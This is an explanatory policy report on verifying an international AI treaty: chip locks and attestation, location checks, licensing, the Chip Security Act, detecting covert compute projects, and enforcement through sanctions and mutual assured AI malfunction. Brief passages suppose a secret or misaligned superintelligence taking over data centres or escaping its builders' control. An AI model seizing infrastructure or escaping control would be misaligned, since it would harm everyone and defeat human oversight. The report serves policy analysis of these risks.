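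Those attackers were amateurs and small companies. The owner of a treaty-locked chip might be a state with electron microscopes, years to work and thousands of chips it could ruin while learning to break the lock. Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against such an owner. In October 2025 academics showed that a home-made device costing under $1,000 could be placed between a server's memory and its processor to recover the secret keys that current Intel and AMD processors use to prove what software they are running.

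Physical attacks would be tolerable if the owner had to repeat them on every chip. If each chip has its own key, stealing one key lets the owner impersonate only that chip, and a large secret training run needs thousands of chips. A flaw in the start-up code is much worse because it makes every chip of that design vulnerable at once.

AI 2027's chips are "tamper-evident", which means that tampering leaves visible damage. Inspectors would still have to visit them. A chip could also respond to tampering by itself. Banks, for example, keep cryptographic keys in devices that erase them when somebody drills into the case. This is harder for an AI chip, which gives off 700 watts or more of heat. The case would have to let the heat out, and technicians would need to repair the server around it without triggering the chip's response.

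### Location checks

Regulators could use a chip's key to check the chip's rough location. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and sends back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the owner can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive faster than that speed allows. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within two milliseconds, the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds.

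*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concluded that developers could add such checks cheaply in software, and that they would be harder to fake than GPS, though less precise. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also favours this method, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It predicts that the checks would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but says their shortcomings have received too little attention. One obvious weakness is that smugglers who extracted the key could use an ordinary computer in Singapore to respond to the checks in place of a chip in Shenzhen.

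Location checks suit export controls better than a treaty. Export controls depend on which country a chip is in, while a treaty inspector would want to know whether it had moved from a declared data centre to a secret one, perhaps nearby. A distance of 50 kilometres adds only half a millisecond to a signal's round trip, and ordinary network delays could hide that. Inspectors could get a better measurement by putting their own server inside the declared site, but with that much access they could count the chips instead.

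A chip's location also reveals little about how it is being used. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

### Licences and meters

Under offline licensing, a chip would work only while it held a valid licence from a regulator. The licence is a small signed file that names the chip and allows it a fixed amount of time or computation. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops. The chip needs no internet connection, because the operator can carry the file into a sealed data centre by hand.

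From 2023 Intel sold a commercial version of this idea, server processors with some functions switched off until the customer bought a licence. In 2024 the researcher James Petrie designed a minimal version for AI chips that manufacturers could deliver by updating the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. He thought existing chips might support it within a year and noted that the H100 seemed to have the necessary security features. He conceded that, without changes to the hardware, an owner could still defeat it with physical attacks. No government has adopted his design.

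Licences that allow a fixed amount of computation depend on metering, in which the chip counts its own operations. An H100 running at half its maximum speed performs about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations a month. Fewer than 400 such chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the size that MIRI's draft treaty would ban, in one month on ordinary monthly licences. A meter limits total computation but can't distinguish one large training run from many answers to customers.

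Yonadav Shavit proposed a more informative record in 2023. Chips would occasionally store a hash of the model weights in their memory, and a developer would later have to show inspectors a legitimate training run that accounted for those hashes. Today's chips have counters for power use and activity, but the owner's software reads them and could report false numbers.

Licences also create a political problem, because whoever issues them can switch the chips off by declining to renew. A treaty could require both governments to sign each licence, but then each could shut down the other's data centres during an unrelated quarrel. Permanent licences would remove that danger, but the chips would keep running if one country abandoned the treaty.

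### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, combines most of these functions in one device. A secure processor sits beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that can destroy the chip if someone breaks in. According to Scher and Thiergart, the secure processor could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory, compare them with the work the operator declared, and control which other chips the AI chip can communicate with. Limiting communication to small groups of chips could prevent large training runs.

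The two governments could change the rules after installing the hardware. A treaty might at first limit the size of groups and later permit only approved models. This flexibility would suit Plan A's rising ceiling, but it also makes the update process the most attractive target, since anyone who could install false rules would control every chip.

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then retrofit it to existing chips, but they wrote that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. Experts consulted for the United Nations brief disagreed more widely about hardware that rival states could use to check each other. Their estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

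| | In products or trials in late 2026 | Only a design |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and attestation | Keys and confidential computing in Nvidia chips; Lucid Computing's trial with 16 H100s | Proof of which model is running that would withstand a state |
| Location | Nvidia's monitoring software | Compulsory checks with keys that a state cannot extract |
| Licensing | Paid unlocking of processor functions | Licences for AI chips signed by two governments |
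| Metering | Ordinary counters and power meters | Counters that the owner cannot falsify |
| FlexHEG | Self-erasing cases for bank equipment | The complete device, fitted to AI chips |

### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require some of this technology, though for a different purpose. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which is not yet law, in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced American chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). In July senators prepared to add it to the annual defence bill with two other bills on chip exports. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*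 (2026).

The committee's version leaves the method open. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a definition that covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, so the Commerce Department could choose periodic audits and leave the chips unchanged. The department would have a year to require a method of detecting illegal diversion, up from 180 days in the original bill. Within the same year, it would have to make a rule on reporting suspected diversion and evidence of tampering. It would have two years to assess more advanced mechanisms and another two to decide whether to require them. If the bill passed in December 2026, the first requirement could arrive as late as December 2027 and any advanced one as late as December 2030.

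The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account.

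Nvidia already has software that could help. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for customers to monitor their chips across several data centres. The data could indicate which country a chip is in, but at first Nvidia wouldn't say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. On 3 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had "developed and deployed" Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, though he added that no company could stop smuggling alone (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

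Senators asked Nvidia's Jensen Huang how many chips had reached Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of passing them to China. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, calls his answers evasive. Nvidia launched its Fleet Intelligence software as optional, and a smuggler has no reason to install it. A treaty would need checks that an unwilling owner could not remove, which are much harder to build.

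### Why a rival would distrust the chip

China has already objected to the possibility of such controls. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip in China, the Chinese internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. In August the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian claimed that a hardware backdoor could allow remote shutdown. Neither the regulator nor the account published technical proof. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches and argued that building them in would help hackers.

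Chinese officials have continued to resist American chip legislation, though not always on these grounds. When the Senate prepared to add the three bills to the defence package, China's embassy in Washington complained about damage to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

A treaty-locked chip would contain much of what the regulator accused Nvidia of hiding, but by agreement. Beijing might accept a lock that it understood and that also applied to the United States, but it would still worry about a second, secret lock. A hidden circuit could leak model weights, or shut the chip down when it received a particular sequence of data. Tests might never find the circuit, because the chip would behave normally until the sequence arrived.

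Taking the chip apart might not help either. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed how a manufacturer could make a chip's random-number generator predictable by changing the chemical treatment of a few transistors. The wiring would look normal under an optical microscope.

Governments have good reason to take the danger seriously. From 1970 the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 countries, and rigged the machines so they could read the messages. The Soviet Union and China never bought them. Washington would have the same fear about a Chinese chip, and both governments would be most reluctant to install a rival's hardware in military systems. AI 2027's treaty depends on replacing the chips in those systems too, because it is meant to make an attack impossible.

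### Designing and making it together

Engineers could reduce the problem by keeping the lock separate from the AI chip. The lock needs very little computing power, so they could build it from simple parts on an old production line, as Kütt and Glaser did with their warhead instrument. The two countries could publish the design, and each could examine it and make its own copies. Neither would have to trust the billions of transistors in the AI chip, as long as the lock controlled everything going in and out.

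They could also fit each chip with two locks, one from each country, so that it would run only when both were unlocked. Each government would trust its own lock to catch the other's violations. The chip's owner could keep the foreign lock from leaking secrets by controlling its outside connections, but could not rule out a hidden shutdown command inside it.

Under inspected manufacture, inspectors would check that factories build the agreed design. They would compare the masks (the stencils that print circuits onto silicon) with that design, watch production, and take finished chips apart. If a factory had altered 1% of its chips, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. Inspectors would then have to recognise the alteration, and they would also have to guard the good chips all the way to the data centre. Companies have occasionally sent employees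 to watch a production run and follow the crates to their destination, a practice that Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes as expensive and prone to abuse.

The small number of advanced factories makes this easier. TSMC alone makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations. *Article VI* of the draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It* would let members make AI chips only under monitoring, with permission to make them serving as an incentive to join.

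But inspectors inside a factory learn how it works. American officials, who have spent years trying to keep advanced manufacturing knowledge out of China, would have to let Chinese inspectors watch some of the world's best production lines. China would have to admit Americans to SMIC's factories while Congress considers a ban on selling China the machines that SMIC needs. For the next few years, a separate, simple lock looks more realistic than a jointly made AI chip.

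### How long replacement would take

Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year, every new chip is treaty-locked from a certain date, and the old chips stay in use. The old chips' share of the stock then halves every year, falling to 1/2ᵗ after t years. If the stock doubled every six months, their share would halve every six months.

| Time since the switch | Old chips' share, stock doubling yearly | Old chips' share, doubling every six months |
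|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 89% | 79% |
| 6 months | 71% | 50% |
| 1 year | 50% | 25% |
| 2 years | 25% | 6% |
| 4 years | 6% | 0.4% |

In AI 2027, the factories convert in August 2028. If the total stock of chips doubles every year, new chips would make up 11% of it by October, which fits "a significant minority" fairly well. The supermajority at the end of the process fits much less well. New chips would still be only 29% of the stock after six months, and would take about 19 months, until March 2030, to reach two-thirds, a common definition of a supermajority.

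The countries could go faster by switching off old chips. In the first six months they would make new chips equal to 41% of the original stock. If they shut down about four-fifths of the old ones, new chips would make up two-thirds of those still running, but total computing power would fall by 38%. After a year they could scrap every old chip and still have as much computing power as they started with. Governments that badly want a deal could do either, but both would be painful in the AI 2027 economy, which by then relies on AI for most of its growth.

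To reach two-thirds in six months without switching anything off, factories would have to make almost five times as many chips as yearly doubling implies. This may be less implausible in the scenario than it would be today, because superintelligences direct production. But the scenario allows about a month between the agreement and the conversion of the factories, while a new chip usually takes years to design and a wafer of advanced chips normally spends about three months in the factory.

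The two countries would also find it hard to finish replacing their chips at the same time. If Huawei's output stayed as far behind Nvidia's as in the analysis that Anthropic cites, China would take longer than the United States. China could speed up by buying treaty-locked chips made for the United States, but it would then depend on a lock it had particular reason to distrust. Alternatively, the United States could slow its own replacement to China's pace.

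After four years, the old chips are only 6% of the stock because the stock has grown 16-fold, but they can still do as much work as on the first day. Even if a tenth of them failed each year, about two-thirds would still work. That may not matter for AI 2027's treaty, which depends on the balance of power between old and new machines. It matters a great deal for a treaty that limits training, because any model the world could train before the switch could still be trained afterwards on chips without locks. If the stock kept doubling every year, the old chips would take ten years to shrink to 0.1% of it, the share that Plan A's most optimistic estimate leaves unmonitored. A training limit would therefore require governments to retrofit, guard or destroy the old chips.

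## Finding hidden chips and secret projects

Governments can lock, guard or destroy only the chips they can find. Monitoring equipment at declared data centres would not detect a covert project, which is secret AI development on undeclared chips in breach of an agreement. To find one, a government would compare the number of chips factories have made with the number it can account for. It would then look for the buildings, electricity and people that the missing chips need.

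### Following chips from the factory

About 99% of the world's AI compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo. Investigators would trace most of the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, as Astral Codex Ten explains.

Such records have already failed to track smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. Public allegations account for almost 300,000. One concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore company that senators asked Nvidia about. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted about 86,000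 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unexplained.

To account for unreported cases, Epoch AI assumed that investigators notice 10–80% of diverted compute, with a median of 25%. This assumption is an informed guess based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. A second estimate, built from the number of dealers in China's grey market and the size of their orders, gave a similar total.

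Factory records avoid the problem of dishonest customers, but only if the factory knows who its customers are. TSMC made more than two million advanced chip dies for Huawei, which ordered them through shell companies. IFP's *The H20 Problem* uses the case to criticise the enforcement of export controls. A factory working for its own government could also report good chips as defective and ship them in secret. Plan A assumes a world stock of about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. A 1% error in counting them would be two million, enough for a very large covert project.

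Customs and financial records can expose unusual purchases, but they miss chips that a country makes at home and pays for through front companies. They also do little to reveal old chips that changed hands before monitoring began.

Ordinary phones and computers are a less likely place to hide a training run. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all those devices in the world, linked together, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The largest successful decentralised training run so far reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips.

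### Looking for buildings, heat and power

An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, or perhaps 1,400 with its share of the server and cooling, so a data centre with 500,000 of them would need about 700 megawatts, the output of a medium-sized power station. Newer chips do more work per watt. If they were four times as efficient, the same computing power would need about 175 megawatts.

Nearly all of that energy turns into heat, which infrared satellites can detect. Ordinary satellite pictures can show cooling equipment and construction work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses such pictures to check what governments tell it and to plan inspections. But the pictures don't show whether the servers inside a building are training a forbidden model or running a shopping website.

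*Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists several ways to evade these checks. A government could put the data centre underground, pump its heat into a large body of water, or build it inside a power plant, where heat and heavy cables attract no attention. It could also divide the chips among many sites. If it used twenty sites with 25,000 H100-equivalents each, every site would need 9 to 35 megawatts, which is normal for a factory. Training across scattered sites would be slower, although methods for this keep improving.

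A 700-megawatt project would be too small to detect in national electricity statistics, because China uses more than 1,000 gigawatts on average and the project would add less than 0.1%. Investigators would need readings from individual substations, which they could get only through the treaty or by spying.

### People who know

A covert project needs engineers, builders and guards, any of whom might reveal it to the other side. If it has 1,000 staff and each has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 63% in the first year and more than 99% within five years. If each person's chance is one in 100,000, the chance that at least one reveals the project is 1% in the first year and about 10% within ten years.

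Rewards can make people more willing to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people received $83 million for reporting Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money. Money is a weaker incentive for someone whose government would treat the report as treason, and who may have relatives at home.

Regular interviews would help people who are afraid to seek out an inspector, because everyone on the list would have to attend. But a government could leave its secret staff off the list, so investigators would also watch for well-known researchers who stopped publishing or changed jobs without explanation. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin about it.

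Intelligence agencies can combine all this with intercepted messages and reports from spies. But their evidence is often hard to use, because publishing it may expose the source, and the accused government will call it a fabrication.

### Three programmes that stayed hidden

Past weapons programmes give a rough idea of how long detection takes.

| | Rules at the time | Secret work under way by | Exposure | Delay |
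|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | A ban without inspections | 1975 | 1989 | About 14 years |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | Inspections of declared sites | About 1982 | 1991 | About 9 years |
| Iran's plant at Natanz | Inspections of declared sites | About 2000 | 2002 | About 2 years |

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975. The Soviet Union joined it while building up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian network of laboratories and factories that worked on weapons. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some prominent Western scientists found this plausible. Convincing evidence from inside the programme came only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain.

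Biopreparat employed about 30,000 people at its height, according to its former deputy director, Ken Alibek. Even if the average was 20,000, there was only one defection of this importance in 280,000 person-years of work. At the same rate, a covert AI project with 1,000 staff would run for an average of 280 years before a similar defection. This overstates the delay, because many Soviet employees did not know what their work was for and few could travel. But if a treaty relied on whistleblowers to expose secret projects in a closed state, detection could still take a very long time.

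In Iraq, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the nuclear centre at Tuwaitha to check the material Iraq had declared. After Israel bombed a reactor there in 1981, Iraq began enriching uranium in secret, partly in other buildings on the same site. It powered a larger plant at Tarmiya through buried cables. Western agencies suspected that Iraq wanted a bomb but missed its main enrichment method, which used huge electromagnets and which most experts considered obsolete. In the summer of 1991, after Iraq had lost a war and had to admit inspectors with much wider powers, a defector told them what to look for and the programme came to light.

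The discovery of Natanz is more encouraging. Construction began around 2000, and an Iranian exile group announced the plant's location about two years later, in August 2002. Commercial satellite pictures soon showed very large underground halls, and IAEA officials visited in February 2003, years before the plant produced enriched uranium in quantity. However, Iran had been secretly acquiring centrifuge technology since the 1980s, and the research behind the plant stayed hidden for much longer.

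A covert AI project that needed a large new data centre would resemble Natanz, and one that used existing buildings would be closer to Iraq's programme. Historians know only about programmes that were discovered, so detection could typically take longer than in these cases. But none of these governments faced inspectors who had spent the previous year counting nearly every relevant machine in the world, as China and the United States would under Plan A.

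### How much Plan A expects China to hide

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated how much AI compute China could acquire without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Its central estimate, which a reader quotes in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's total (an 80% interval), with a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. This assumes that China starts diverting chips one year before the deal and that both governments are competent.

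Other descriptions of the plan use different figures, but most are consistent when converted to the same scale. The table uses the scenario's world total of 200 million and its assumption that about half goes to AI research.

| Estimate | Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of world total | Declared research compute for each hidden unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic end of the interval | 200,000 | 0.1% | 500 |
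| The storyline about a covert project | 500,000 | 0.25% | 200 |
| Median | 1.5 million | 0.75% | 67 |
| Pessimistic end of the interval | 2.8 million | 1.4% | 36 |
| 98.5% of chips located | 3 million | 1.5% | 33 |

The 98.5% figure comes from Astral Codex Ten and probably rounds the pessimistic end of the interval. Astral Codex Ten applies it to China's own chips, which overstates the inspectors' position. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If that share held in 2029, China would have 18 million H100-equivalents, and a hidden stock of 1.5 million would be about 8% of them.

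The median also covers only the first stage of cheating, when China removes the chips from the supply chain. China would then have to run them undetected for years. The AI Futures Project thinks other countries would very likely detect a project of 500,000 H100-equivalents even without new technology, though it is less sure of this than of its other estimates.

Past chip smuggling helps show whether these figures are realistic. Smugglers had probably brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, which would be 0.33% of the 2029 total, between the storyline and the median. They were avoiding American export officials, who could not search Chinese data centres. Hiding chips from inspectors inside China should be harder, but a government would be better at it than a network of dealers. The project says its members had different intuitions on the subject and are still substantially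 uncertain.

### Why a secret project would be slow

In the storyline with 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents, declared AI research has 100 million, or 200 times as many. If the race had continued, companies would have built superintelligence in 2031, about a year after the deal took full effect. A reader of the scenario was baffled that the covert project seemed to need until 2043 or 2044 to do that year's work.

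The AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress. A project with 0.5% of the compute can try far fewer ideas and has to test them on smaller models.

A simple calculation gives a delay of about the right size. Suppose research speed rises with the square root of compute, so that four times the compute doubles the speed. Returns diminish because some experiments must wait for the results of others. A project with 1/200 of the compute would then take √200, or about 14, years to do one year's work. With the median stock of 1.5 million, it would take about eight years, and with three million, about six.

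Whether a secret project would need more than a decade therefore depends on how much China hides. Astral Codex Ten gives "somewhere north of a decade" for a hidden stock of 1.5%, six times the stock in the storyline. Either the project's model gives compute more weight than the square root does, or the summary combines the storyline's date with the larger stock.

### What would speed it up

The main weakness in this argument is that a covert project can copy the algorithms that Plan A requires companies to publish. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, one of the scenario's supplements, gives "very rough" estimates that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak if nearly all research were public, 47% if researchers worked inside guarded sites and published only edited reports, and 14% if they could not leave or send information out.

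We can use the square-root rule to estimate how much this matters. Suppose the storyline's covert project does no useful research on algorithms itself but copies some share of the progress that declared laboratories make. For each share, the table gives the number of years the project would need to do one year of the racing companies' work.

| Share of progress that leaks | Algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year | Algorithms improve threefold a year |
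|---|---|---|
| None | 14 years | 14 years |
| 14% | 12 years | 10 years |
| 47% | 9 years | 6 years |
| 67% | 8 years | 5 years |

These figures suggest that the speed of published progress matters more than secrecy. The covert project takes eight years if progress is slow and two-thirds of it leaks, but six if progress is fast and less than half of it leaks. These figures are not a reason to change the AI Futures Project's dates, because its own model is more detailed and already allows for leaks.

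The AI Futures Project similarly thinks it is incredibly difficult to keep algorithms secret from a determined state, because researchers can memorise them. It mainly proposes discovering fewer of them. Under Plan A, regulators steer companies towards improving their models with more compute, which a covert project cannot copy, and towards methods that work only at a very large scale. Publication is also meant to reduce discoveries by removing the profit from a secret breakthrough. It would give cheats some help, but the AI Futures Project accepts this in return for better public scrutiny, because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects.

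It is doubtful that regulators could slow algorithmic progress enough. In the discussion of the scenario, one critic imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a technique that makes its model slightly smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff and dozens of other complaints to handle, and by the time it acts, companies in Europe and America have copied the technique. The critic doubts that such a system could slow progress by more than a factor of two. If algorithms would otherwise improve threefold a year, they would still improve about 1.7-fold a year at half the pace, and the covert project in the table would need about seven years with open research. A member of the AI Futures Project has conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation, since publication alone would not be enough.

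A single algorithmic discovery could matter more than steady leaks. Another reader pointed out that, on some estimates, a human brain performs about as many operations per second as one H100. If researchers found an algorithm as efficient as the brain, 1.5 million chips would do the work of an enormous workforce. The project replied that this is a reason to rely on compute and restrict algorithmic research, as Plan A does. The reader then asked what would stop a secret project from rediscovering the forbidden algorithms. Limited compute would slow that search, but a lucky idea may not need many experiments.

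A covert project could also steal a finished model. To prevent this, Plan A limits the information leaving research data centres to about one megabyte a second. At that speed, a thief could still copy out a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, in 12 days. The limit is useful mainly because the sites would also publish a copy of everything they sent out, which would make the theft harder to disguise.

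As long as inspectors control the factories, a covert project benefits less from better hardware. Its hidden chips would also wear out. If a tenth failed each year, only about a third would still work after ten years. But progress in chipmaking makes it easier to build a small secret factory or to divert a useful amount of compute in a few boxes. Astral Codex Ten warns that once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, no deal could work without trust, because anyone might be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

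### Could it win?

In its storyline, the AI Futures Project puts a covert project's chance of winning below 10%, because such a project must both stay hidden and make fast enough progress. For example, if these were independent and each had a 30% chance, the overall chance would be 9%.

That estimate seems reasonable if a secret project needs 14 years, because few programmes of any size stay hidden that long. The estimate looks too low if leaks reduce the time to seven years, since Iraq hid its enrichment programme for nine. Plan A would use far more inspectors and better satellites than Iraq faced. In later years it would also rely on AI-designed lie detectors, which would let each government question the other's officials. The AI Futures Project says these detectors are part of why everyone is confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. It puts the chance of inventing them at about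 two-thirds if AI stays at the level of top human experts, and says the case for Plan A doesn't depend on them.

Beijing might try a covert project even with a low chance of winning, since it could still gain from a deal that slowed America. It could also keep a hidden stock of chips as insurance against American cheating, and Washington might do the same. The estimate of less than 10% covers only the chance of victory, so inspectors can infer little from it about how many covert projects to expect.

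Some critics want governments to destroy chip factories and many existing chips, which they say would make any hidden chips less dangerous. A secret AI would then have no robot factories or huge data centres to take over, and building them would be easy to notice. The AI Futures Project thinks this might work as well as Plan A or better, but warns that a covert project with 100,000 chips could be years ahead of everyone else in a world that had given up advanced computing. The same project would be insignificant beside Plan A's data centres.

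In the scenario, the deal begins about a year before AI can fully automate programming, so a covert project starts with models that still need a lot of human help. The AI Futures Project would worry much more about covert projects if the deal began after that point, because the cheaters could then take AIs that can do research with them.

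## Enforcement and how long a deal can last

A government that catches the other side cheating can resume racing, impose sanctions, or destroy what the other side has built. In the Centre for Future Generations' "Unstable pause", the only penalty is a return to racing. An American president lets research agents run, and China does the same within days. AI 2027's slowdown ending needs little punishment because chips locked to the treaty's terms make cheating nearly impossible. MIRI's draft starts with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, while Plan A includes a threat to the cheating side's data centres. Another proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction, relies on the threat of sabotage and needs no treaty.

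### Sanctions, then force

The inspections in MIRI's draft can expose secret violations but can't stop a country that breaks the rules openly. Scher and colleagues would first deny AI chips and chipmaking machines to countries that stay outside the agreement. If members discover anyone working towards superintelligence, they would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions. They could then escalate to other ways of disrupting or slowing the project, as governments have done to enforce nonproliferation agreements. Past examples include Israel's bombing of Iraq's reactor in 1981 and Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010.

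Sanctions work slowly. The UN Security Council first imposed them on Iran's nuclear programme in December 2006, and Iran accepted lasting limits in 2015. In between, Iran expanded from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000. The Stuxnet cyberattack worked faster, but Iran soon replaced the lost centrifuges.

These penalties would also be much harder to use against the United States or China than against a smaller country. Each would have a veto on the draft's governing council and could retaliate against sanctions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might have to choose between tolerating the risk of a covert project and leaving the agreement to build superintelligence themselves.

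A speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* points out that a country gains an advantage over its enemies by secretly building a bomb, but a misaligned superintelligence would also kill the people who broke the deal to build it. That risk would not deter a leader who trusts the country's own engineers to keep control.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that the threat of sabotage already restrains the AI race. It calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI.

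Suppose one country tries to build superintelligence first. If it loses control, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it can dominate its rivals. Either way the rivals' survival is at stake, so they will disable the project before it succeeds. A government that expects this has no reason to try. The threats form a ladder:

1. Spies read the developer's internal messages and learn what to attack.
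2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt the training data, damage the model or make chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks shut down a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles hit the data centre or its power station.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The arrangement is supposed to be stable because attacking is much easier than defending. No one can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could still sabotage it during construction or bribe the staff.

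To maintain this balance, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain in advance what they would do at each step, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. The last idea comes from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each would stay vulnerable to the other. Governments would also have to distinguish projects that threaten the balance from those that merely serve customers. The most dangerous sign would be AIs carrying out AI research on their own.

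MAIM could come to resemble a treaty. The threat of attack gives each side leverage to demand inspections, and Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest off-switches that several countries control together. They say the standoff is "not meant to persist for decades" and hope that growing wealth will improve relations until countries can develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision.

### Seeing the danger in time

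Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an obvious explosion, MAIM requires a government to act before its rival succeeds, based on whatever its spies have found. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives four reasons to doubt that they would find enough.

Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms are harder to detect and may matter more. DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 surprised senior American officials. Progress could also be too fast for a rival to interpret the evidence and respond. Research takes place in many laboratories, some spread over several sites. Finally, a spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it, so each side has reason to treat the other's monitoring as theft.

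Overestimating or underestimating the threat from a rival could be disastrous. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, for example, Washington might mistake this for a bid for dominance and attack. If China discovered a powerful new design and Washington missed it, the deterrent would fail. Each side also has a reason to strike first, because it knows the other may attack on a suspicion.

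Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a real bid in any year, and that spies notice 90% of real bids but raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. The yearly chance of a correct alarm is then 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5%, and the chance of a false one is 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5%. About two alarms in three would be false, and the chance of at least one false alarm over ten years would be 63%. If inspections cut the false-alarm rate to 1%, more than four alarms in five would be real.

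Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. With inspections, governments would not have to rely on spies alone. They also suggest that AI systems could inspect a site and report only whether it complied. A government that was unsure could begin with a cyberattack, which is less likely than a missile strike to start a war.

AI Frontiers replies that the AI inspectors don't exist yet and may arrive too late. Hendrycks and colleagues favor hidden cyberattacks partly because training runs often go wrong anyway, which makes sabotage hard to notice. But an attack won't deter a government that doesn't know about it, and a government whose training run fails by accident may blame its rival. MAIM probably describes how a frightened government would behave, but to keep the peace it needs much of the inspection system that a treaty would set up.

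### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a party that starts cheating needs to gain a decisive advantage. The term comes from nuclear policy, where it usually means the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. A penalty can stop a cheating party only if the other side detects the violation and acts within the breakout time.

Better algorithms shorten the time a deal can last, because they reduce the number of chips a project needs. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues assume, a project that needed 100,000 chips at the start would need about 1,200 after four years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold on its own, which equals nearly two years of progress at that rate.

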